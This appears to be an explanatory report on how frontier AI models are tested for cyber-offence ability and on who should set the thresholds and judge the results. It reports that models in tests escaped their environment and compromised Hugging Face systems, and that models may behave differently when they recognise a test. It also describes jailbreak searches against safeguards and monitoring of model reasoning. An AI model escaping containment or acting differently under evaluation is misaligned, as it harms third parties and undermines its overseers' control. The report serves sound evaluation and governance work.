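# Testing frontier AI models for cyber-offence: self-audits, shared infrastructure and external standards

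## What a cyber-offence evaluation is and who carries it out

A cyber-offence evaluation measures how much an AI model can contribute to an attack on computer systems. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) run these evaluations before releasing a model and often again afterwards. Government institutes and private firms run them too. The results help a company decide who may use the model, which requests the model should refuse and, in principle, whether to release it at all.

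### Why developers test before release

Cyber-offence skills are dual-use. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help an engineer repair it or a criminal exploit it. Making models bad at security to remove the risk would therefore also deprive defenders of valuable help.

*The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's (2026) testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used AI agents (models that act through software tools) at several stages of cyberattacks. It also reports that fairly unsophisticated criminals have begun to profit from AI-generated ransomware.

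A developer that tests its model before release can respond to the results by adding filters, reserving the strongest version for vetted defenders, or withholding the model. It has fewer options after release. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can run a copy and remove the protections.

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capability levels and sets out what the developer will do when a model reaches them. A threshold is the capability level at which a safety framework or rule requires stronger safeguards. A cyber-offence evaluation provides evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it seldom settles the question by itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to rely on several kinds of evidence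 together, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

### Uplift, and what counts as too much of it

Uplift is how much a model adds to a person's ability to carry out a cyberattack, beyond what they could do with the tools they already have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of a group of beginners can break into a practice system using a search engine and free software, and that 25 per cent of a similar group succeed when they also have the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. A developer who reported only the 25 per cent would overstate the model's effect, because that figure includes people who could have succeeded without it.

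Frameworks tend to set their cyber thresholds at one of two capabilities. The first is uplift, where a model gives people with little expertise enough help to mount a sophisticated attack. The second is autonomy, where a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end without human help. Autonomy is an extreme case of uplift, since the person who starts such a model needs almost no skill.

However, the companies word their thresholds quite differently. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in January 2026 Amazon's threshold concerned material uplift to a moderately skilled attacker, someone with roughly an undergraduate's grasp of offensive security. Meta asked whether a model could automate the complete takeover of a corporate-sized network that followed best security practice. OpenAI's "High" level included automated operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Microsoft used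 a four-level scale.

None of these sentences translates directly into a test score. "Reasonably hardened", for example, has no precise meaning. The Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" and "material" leave developers to use their own judgement, which makes companies hard to compare. Whoever defines these terms decides much of the result before anyone runs a test. The Forum's report also notes that the frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and contain little about help to expert, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most damage.

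### What the tests look like

The simplest practical test is the capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. Security professionals used these exercises to train and compete long before anyone gave them to AI models. They suit automated testing because the model either produces the string or does not. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its challenges from beginner to expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved expert challenges 73 per cent of the time. No model had solved any of them before April 2025.

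A challenge of this kind tests one skill, but real intruders have to combine many, moving from machine to machine over hours or weeks. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which a model can attempt such a multi-step attack. One of AISI's ranges, called "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes both this range and a smaller one, which imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps. Later in 2026, AISI saw a newer version of Mythos Preview finish both, though not on every attempt. The ranges were easier to attack than many real networks because nobody was defending them.

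A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out its full ability through tools, prompts and computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during an attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no plateau observed. A low score may therefore mean a weak model or too little elicitation. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, may also change how it behaves.

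Commercial models normally refuse plainly criminal requests, which can hide what they are able to do. Safeguards-off testing means testing a model with its misuse filters reduced or disabled, to measure the most it can do. This is prudent because attackers will look for ways around the filters. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test at three points: before adding safeguards, to measure the model's full ability; after adding them, to see how much they help; and as close to release as possible, to catch any ability that late training has added.

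This realism is risky because it means giving a capable model with few inhibitions a set of hacking tools and instructions to break into something. Containment refers to the technical and procedural measures meant to keep a tested model from acting outside the test. It failed at several organisations in 2026. That October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such failures.

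### Who does the testing

Developers carry out the largest share of these evaluations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and others have internal safety and security teams that test their companies' models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also fund the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which they exchange information about threats and write common guidance. Meserole, its executive director, says the Forum has allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations. The Forum is a good source on what its members agree about, though not a neutral one on whether their arrangements are adequate.

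AISI is a British government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute said it had bet early on automated tests, partly because it often has only brief access to models before release.

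Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Developers work with the centre voluntarily. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and that developers frequently gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed.

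The American centre is small for the work it has. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST lists an item on a Chinese model released in August. Later that month, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on measuring uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

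Outside government, a small, young group of organisations specialises in evaluating AI systems. METR studies how far these systems can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks on their own, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity evaluations. Hurel and colleagues count both as third-party evaluators because they define the term to include any organisation distinct from the developer. That definition is too broad for questions of responsibility. It groups a firm that builds a test to a developer's order and hands over the score with a body that may publish an unwelcome conclusion, and their positions are very different even if they run the same test. An outside firm that builds or runs tests for a developer under contract is a contracted evaluator. The term "third-party evaluator" is better reserved for a body separate from the developer that reaches and reports its own conclusions.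 The same organisation can play either role, depending on the terms of the engagement.

### Three jobs that the word "audit" runs together

People use the word "audit" for nearly all the work behind a developer's claim that a new model falls below its cyber threshold. That work includes three separate jobs, and any one of them can go badly while the others go well. The first is setting the threshold. The second is testing the model, which includes building the test, equipping the model and recording what happens. The third is judging whether the record supports the developer's claim. If the threshold is set so high that a model could do serious harm without reaching it, even a flawless test offers little reassurance. Even with a sensible threshold, the test may still miss what the model can do if the tester gives it too small a budget.

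AISI's work on Mythos Preview shows how different organisations can divide these jobs. AISI, an outside evaluator, ran the tests and published its own conclusion that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It could not tell from the evidence whether the model could defeat well-defended ones. AISI did not rule on whether the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold, which in January 2026 was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic set that threshold and was responsible for deciding whether the model had crossed it.

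In the industry's own account of outside assessment, outsiders also have no say in where the threshold should be. Hurel and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessors three functions: confirming that a developer's evaluations are sound, testing its claims by independent methods, and adding to its staff and skills. The first and second involve checking, and the second and third involve running tests.

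The work of an evaluation can be divided in four ways. In a self-audit, the developer sets the standard, runs or commissions the test, and judges the result. A contracted evaluator may run the test, but the evaluation is still a self-audit if the developer judges the result. In a third-party evaluation, an outside party that the developer does not control judges the result, either instead of the developer or in addition to it. How much a legally required audit changes this division depends on what the statute requires the auditor to check.

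| Arrangement | Who sets the threshold | Who runs the test | Who checks the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Contracted evaluation | Developer | Outside firm, on the developer's terms | Developer |
| Third-party evaluation | Usually the developer | Third-party evaluator, with access the developer grants | Third-party evaluator, as far as its access allows |
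| Legally required audit | The law or a standard it names; the developer, if the law only holds it to its own framework | Developer or auditor | Auditor |

The last row warrants some caution because an auditor who can check only whether a company followed its own framework may find that the company complied fully with a weak policy.

Moving all the jobs from the developer to another organisation is not enough either. A US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told federal agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency both help set the standard and decide which models meet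 it, leaving no outsider in a position to catch a mistake. Critics make the same objection to self-audits.

So the useful question is which of the three jobs governments and the public can leave to a developer alone. There are three main views:

- Developers should remain responsible for all three jobs, because nobody else knows the model as well or can test it as early.
- Outside auditors should check developers' claims against an external standard, a requirement written by someone other than the developer, because a company with a product to release is a poor judge of its own results.
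- The industry should build shared infrastructure, meaning test environments, software, task sets and reporting channels that several developers or evaluators use in common, because separate private tests are hard to compare and each has to be secured separately.

Shared infrastructure is compatible with both self-audits and external standards, since a company's own staff or an independent auditor could use a common cyber range. But agreeing to use the same range would not settle how well a model has to perform on it before stronger safeguards become compulsory.

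## How developers test whether a model gives attackers meaningful help

A developer cannot test a new model by letting criminals use it in real attacks, so it uses substitute tasks. It first writes a threat model, which describes who might use the model to cause serious harm and how. It then sets a threshold, chooses tasks that resemble parts of a real attack, gives the model enough tools and computing power to show what it can do, and compares the results with the threshold. Finally, it decides whether to release the model and with what protections.

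For a weak model, this chain yields a fairly simple argument that the model could not carry out a serious attack or contribute much to one. The attack would require certain skills, and the model failed easier tasks that test those skills, even though the testers tried hard to help it succeed. Safety engineers call a written argument with evidence for each step a safety case. This one is an inability argument, and it can be wrong if the threat model leaves out an important route to harm, the tasks miss the skills that matter, or the testers made too little effort.

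This method also works only while the model fails the easier task. Passing does not prove that the model could manage the real attack, but the developer can no longer cite the test as a reason to say that it could not. During 2026 the strongest models began to pass the tests that developers had relied on for this purpose.

### From threat model to threshold

Threat modelling starts with the worst outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum suggests studying past disasters such as NotPetya, the destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, and the Morris Worm, which disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. The developer then works through the kill chain, the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, and asks what skill, money and tools each step takes. Some steps are bottlenecks that stop most would-be attackers, and a model adds the most danger where it removes one of them. For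 example, many people can already write a persuasive phishing email, so a bigger bottleneck is finding an unknown flaw in a well-defended system and turning it into a working attack, which very few people can do.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, names three catastrophic scenarios: self-spreading attack code aimed at a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether the model reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. It also considers harm that no user requested, such as a model breaking into someone else's systems.

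The scenarios a developer chooses shape what it tests. Meta, for example, has a cyber threshold for widespread economic damage through fraud and scams. OpenAI's three cyber scenarios do not include fraud, so they do not require a test for it.

Most companies base their thresholds on capability, meaning what the model can do, because it tracks danger better than computing power and is easier to measure than risk. The amount of computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. People care about the probability and severity of harm, but nobody can estimate them reliably. A company can also describe a specific harmful event and ask how far the model would help bring it about, though realistic scenarios are hard to define.

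The Frontier Model Forum collected the wording of its members' cyber thresholds in January 2026. Google DeepMind's first threshold described a model that gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's threshold, quoted in the previous section, gave as examples complex malware, large intrusions that are hard to detect, and new chains of zero-day exploits. A zero-day exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists.

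OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It reaches "Critical" if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity and turn them into working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

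These definitions call for different kinds of evidence. Google DeepMind's refers to expected harm, so applying it requires estimates of how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do, as well as test scores. OpenAI's Critical level is easier to demonstrate in a laboratory, because testers can try the model against a current browser or operating system, but a successful demonstration would still leave it unclear how many systems count as "many".

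To turn such sentences into actual tasks, the Forum recommends checking whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at planning an attack, finding a new zero-day, developing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without help. The Forum advises developers to consider these abilities together, since a model that is moderately good at all of them may be more dangerous than one that excels at a single step.

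### What each kind of test can show

The easiest tests to run are knowledge questions, often in multiple-choice form. A developer can ask every new model thousands of them and compare the scores directly. A model that does not understand how networks work is unlikely to help anyone break into one, so a poor score is informative. But a good score shows little more than textbook knowledge, and the model may have seen the questions and answers during training, a problem known as contamination.

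Capture-the-flag challenges test whether a model can use that knowledge. Models have improved at them quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50 per cent, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. But a model attempting a challenge knows that a flag exists and has clear instructions to retrieve it, while a real attacker may spend days in a system without knowing whether it contains anything worth stealing. Solutions to many public challenges are online, so contamination is a problem here too. Developers also give their models different tools and prompts, which makes scores hard to compare between companies.

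Vulnerability benchmarks use more realistic targets. In ExploitBench, for example, the model receives information about 41 flaws in a real browser component, all since repaired, and tries to turn each into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been shown but succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled from its training.

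OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra scored 39 per cent on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. Memory is an obvious explanation for part of the gap, but differences in scoring may also contribute. The older test gives credit for partial progress and pools five attempts at each flaw, whereas OpenAI describes the newer test's results as rates of complete success. The lower score is hardly reassuring, because during the newer test Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted there.

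Grading can also distort the results. OpenAI concluded that the public grading software for SEC-bench Pro, which has 183 confirmed flaws for models to find, could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw. This limited the score any model could get. OpenAI replaced the software with an AI agent that examines how the model reached its answer, and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. A company that grades its own model can thus make a test more accurate, but outsiders need to know about the change to compare the new score with older ones.

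Cyber ranges are the best available substitute for a real intrusion into a company, and they can reveal weaknesses in a model that separate challenges miss, such as losing track of a plan after several hours. Their main weakness is the lack of opposition. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the ranges AISI used in spring 2026 had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. A model that set off many alerts could therefore do as well as one that avoided them.

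Developers also use red-team exercises, in which security experts work directly with a model to look for dangerous abilities. Unlike an automated test, experts can follow up a surprising result. But their findings are less consistent, because a different team might have tried different things.

Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers divide volunteers at random, give only one group the model, and set both groups the same security tasks. Most other tests leave out the human user, so they can underestimate how much a weak model helps someone who can correct its mistakes, or overestimate how much a capable model helps a beginner who does not know what to ask for.

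Such trials are slow and need a lot of people. In the previous section's invented example, the model raises beginners' success rate from 10 to 25 per cent. A trial would need roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A developer working to a release date may well struggle to recruit and supervise 200 suitable beginners.

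The tools that the control group may use can matter as much as the group's size. Amazon's threshold counts only uplift beyond what publicly available research and tools provide. If the control group may use last year's AI models, each new model might add only a little to its predecessor, and no single release would show much uplift, even if beginners had become far more dangerous over several releases. A comparison with search engines alone would capture the whole change, but it would attribute abilities that people already had to the newest model.

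### How quickly the results go out of date

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI tried to measure the growth of these abilities using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite and relied on expert estimates for the others. It then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

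In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. If growth continues steadily at the revised rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, in six months, so a horizon of 16 minutes would become one of nearly 39. A six-month-old result would therefore understate what the best current model can do by the same factor. With the older estimate, the factor would be about 1.7.

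Other estimates are similar. AISI compared its own with software engineering data from the evaluation organisation METR, which implied a doubling every 4.2 months over the same period. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested its tasks with ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber-offence since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These estimates share a method, so they could share its faults. But AISI's estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

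Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either doubling rate predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth, partly because it had few tasks left that they could not reliably solve. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them.

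Researchers call a test saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer detect improvement. AISI had kept its test usable by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without this limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models from different years comparable but understates what they can do, probably most for recent models, which benefit most from extra tokens. A time horizon measured under the limit is therefore useful for tracking a trend but may be a poor basis for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

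AISI allowed 40 times as many tokens on its cyber ranges, up to 100 million. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested still could not complete "Cooling Tower", the industrial range. The later version completed it in three of ten attempts and completed "The Last Ones", the corporate range, in six of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range twice in ten attempts according to AISI's first account, and three times according to a later one. With only ten attempts, one run changes the success rate by ten percentage points, so small differences between models don't mean much.

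The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview is harder to dismiss. Developers keep training a model after giving testers an early copy, and if that training adds a significant ability, an evaluation can be out of date before the model is released. This is a strong reason to repeat the tests on the final version, though testers have very little time to do so.

Models with published weights trail the best closed ones. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the most capable systems before similar abilities become available without protections. If an evaluation understates a closed model's ability, defenders may waste some of that time.

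### GPT-6 Astra, from threshold to release

OpenAI placed its models before GPT-6 Astra, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level. Before releasing Astra, it announced that preliminary results were so strong that it could not rule out the Critical level. Without waiting for proof that Astra had reached that level, OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, monitored their use inside the company, and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules.

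OpenAI also needed new tests. It had used a set of capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, a public vulnerability benchmark, to decide whether a model had reached High, but both were saturated by the time of Astra, and OpenAI retired them. Some of the replacements may soon be saturated too. One of them, SRE-Bench, tests whether a model can work out how programs behave without seeing their source code, and uses privately written programs to avoid contamination. Astra solved 99.2 per cent of its challenges within four attempts.

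The most telling evidence came from a different kind of test, in which OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The model had web access and could direct up to 64 copies working in parallel. The experts supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, it broke through the browser's protections. When the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and did not name the products.

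Irregular, working with OpenAI, ran its own tests, including FrontierCyber, a suite of 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system and on an up-to-date mobile device, among other targets. It also attacked a browser successfully, but Irregular had switched off one of its main protections, so that result alone would not amount to a complete break-in.

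Irregular had grouped the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be. Astra solved 63 per cent of the "Easy" challenges, 30 per cent of the "Medium" ones and 39 per cent of the "Hard" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones. Even specialists seem to have trouble predicting which tasks a model will fail. This is a problem for inability arguments, which assume that a model that fails easier tasks will also fail harder ones. However, neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

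This last finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had reached Critical, a level defined by attacks on hardened systems. The two organisations tested different targets in different conditions. OpenAI's model had web access and many hours to work, whereas Irregular's test environments had no connection to the public internet. They may also have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI reached a more alarming conclusion than Irregular's results alone would have supported, which shows that developers do not always use their control over the verdict to play down a danger.

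OpenAI released Astra even though the model had reached Critical, a rating that does not forbid release. The company could no longer argue that Astra was incapable of serious harm, so it had to argue that its safeguards would stop people from using the harmful abilities. Those safeguards include training the model to refuse, automated monitoring of conversations, and restrictions on suspicious accounts. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests in tests with prompts written to get around its refusals, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

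Comparing ordinary and trusted access gives some idea of how much these protections matter. In OpenAI's test, the standard version of Astra completes 2.4 per cent of requests for a demonstration attack that proves a flaw is real, while the version for vetted defenders completes 92 per cent. The ability is still there, and mostly filters and an identity check separate the two groups of users. OpenAI's threat model includes criminals who take over a trusted user's account.

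Four private firms searched for reusable ways around the cyber and biological safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's automated searches found new methods that got the model to help with exploits, and the company took steps to block them. These searches could use the model's internal reasoning and OpenAI's confidential safeguard policies, an advantage outsiders lacked.

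OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary but withheld details that might help attackers. Although outside firms contributed, this was a self-audit in the previous section's terms, because OpenAI set the threshold, chose the testers and judged the results.

AISI published its own findings on 1 December, almost three months after the release. In consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it had built a new range called Zero Energy, which had stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded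 in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026).

The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which would be very unlikely if its true success rate on this network were below about 78 per cent. The quickest run took five hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated computing cost of $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the range's designers had expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

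Results from Zero Energy may not carry over to a typical company, because AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, a set-up mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching. Repeated runs on one network also provide little evidence about other networks. But AISI's test filled a gap in OpenAI's evidence. The browser and operating-system tests concerned OpenAI's first route to Critical, through zero-days in hardened products. Zero Energy is closer to the second, in which a model devises an entire attack from a broad goal, and the Astra models found routes through it that AISI had not intended.

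The main comparisons between the two generations of model look like this:

| Test | Who ran it | What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | Work out how programs behave without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | Exploit flaws in software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Attack current software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
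| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Carry out long, multi-stage attacks | 27% on average | 59% on average |
| Atomic Challenges: evasion | Irregular | Avoid detection | 51% on average | 52% on average |
| Zero Energy | AISI | Take over a better-secured corporate network | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |

Astra was much better than its predecessor at finding flaws and linking the steps of an attack, but hardly any better at staying hidden. Staying hidden was also the skill that Zero Energy tested least, because nobody was watching. The existing results therefore leave considerable doubt about how Astra would fare against a company whose security staff were alert and able to respond. AISI said in its time-horizon study that it was adding active defences to its ranges.

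## The case for developers testing themselves

Few people seem to think that developers alone should test their models. Meserole, whose Forum the largest developers fund, declined in his testimony to advocate any particular policy. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, supports independent assessments and stronger public institutions to test models before release. The case for self-audits is therefore mostly implicit, and has to be inferred from how developers have arranged their own decisions, the reasons they give when they act on a result, and the work of researchers who want to strengthen internal checks.

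Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. A committee of the board oversees the decision, and no regulator or outside evaluator has a vote.

### What a developer can do that an outsider cannot

Speed is probably the best argument for developers testing their own models. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tested Astra over a few days in early August, reached its preliminary finding on the night of 6 August, and announced both that finding and a pause in internal work the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. An outside auditor would have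 needed access to the model, or at least to the results, before starting work.

A developer can also test a model while it is still in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, for the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it carried out smaller runs and checked how the models behaved. An evaluator who receives a nearly finished model is too late to influence these decisions. The timing matters because a model can do harm before its release, for instance if a thief copies it or it attacks other systems during a test.

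Outsiders must also negotiate for information that a developer's staff already have. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, received only limited, temporary access to the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models. By contrast, OpenAI's own monitoring software inspects a model's internal activity as the model produces each token. If the software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A developer can also review its old records when a new worry arises, as Anthropic has done with its test runs.

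But developers may not use all the access they have. OpenAI acknowledges that it had not previously monitored every training and test run in which a model could use tools. It extended the monitoring after models in its own cyber tests broke out of their environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Developers also have reason to keep test results secret. Cyber tests now turn up real zero-days, and the more organisations hold the results, the more places someone could steal them from. Detailed descriptions of a developer's safeguards could help attackers too. Meserole adds that companies want to know when the public could legally obtain sensitive information they have voluntarily given to government agencies. OpenAI still let both Irregular and AISI test Astra, so secrecy can't be a decisive objection to outside testing. It is a better argument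 for choosing testers carefully and requiring them to protect what they learn.

These are good reasons for developers to run tests and act on early results, but they do not show that developers should also set the threshold or make the final decision on whether a model has crossed it. A company can pause work the day it sees a worrying result and let someone else check its conclusions later.

### How an internal audit function would work

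Gomez and colleagues propose a permanent internal audit function within the company to examine how the rest of the organisation manages its risks. It reports directly to the board, so that it does not depend on the managers whose work it examines. Internal auditing dates from the 1930s and is now standard in banks and listed companies. A chief audit executive proposes a plan, usually for the next 12 months, and the board approves it.

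In a cyber-offence evaluation, the safety team would still run the capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges. The auditors would examine whether the tests were sound and whether the company had followed its own rules in acting on the results. This would still be a self-audit, because the developer would control the threshold and the verdict, but the evidence would have been reviewed by people with no stake in the release date.

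The company would first have to decide whether the auditors should examine the model or the systems around it. Examining the model means checking whether the tests reflect its real abilities and whether its filters withstand attack. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date quickly. Ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills needed to examine the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logs and incident response, and their findings last longer. But they might find that the company would notice an attempt to get around its filters without learning how often such attempts succeed.

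Auditing governance is cheaper still. Auditors would check, for example, whether anyone had released a model without the required approval. On its own, a governance audit can be badly misleading. Equifax, the American credit agency that suffered a huge data breach in 2017, had documented its risks and incident procedures but had failed to patch known flaws. Gomez and colleagues think that auditing the model, the systems and the governance together gives the most reliable picture but costs the most in total.

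The company must also decide whether to use in-house auditors or an outside firm. In-house auditors know the company and work behind its existing security, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Auditors recruited from the safety team may also have to check controls they helped design, unless the company imposes a waiting period. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent. But it needs to see more sensitive material, knows less about how the company works, and may hope to sell it other services.

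Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in specialists for particular audits and decides what each may see. This arrangement is harder to coordinate and can leave it unclear who is responsible for getting problems fixed. A company can also change its arrangement later. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

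Deciding how often to audit is harder for AI developers than for banks. Other industries typically audit their high-risk areas once a year. At AISI's revised rate of growth, the length of cyber task that the best models can complete would increase almost sixfold in a year. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three new models could appear between annual audits. Quarterly audits would keep up better, but each can take several weeks and draws staff away from safety work.

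Auditors can also carry out a quick review after an unexpected result, but this typically takes six to eight weeks, and OpenAI responded to its first Astra results within days. Only continuous auditing, in which software constantly checks the company's controls, could match that pace. However, it would collect a great deal of sensitive data, and someone would have to audit the software. The paper proposes annual audits for governance, more frequent audits for the fastest-changing risks, and continuous checks for systems that software can monitor.

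Finally, the company has to decide what the auditors may see. Professional standards call for unrestricted access, which is an uncomfortable principle when the material includes the weights of a model that can break into a browser. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information:

| Information | Examples | Security risk of sharing it | What auditors cannot properly check without it |
|---|---|---|---|
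| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Low | Who is responsible for each decision |
| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation | Moderate | Whether the company has designed its tests and controls well |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Medium to high | Whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results | Highest | What the model can do and whether technical controls work |

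A company can reduce the risk by limiting how long auditors have access, monitoring their sessions, or making them work in a secure room. If it still withholds technical information, the auditors should say they can offer only limited assurance.

The proposal adapts practices from other industries and offers no results from a trial at an AI company. It might well catch careless testing or a missed approval. But internal auditors report to the board, so the public would still depend on the company to disclose what the auditors found.

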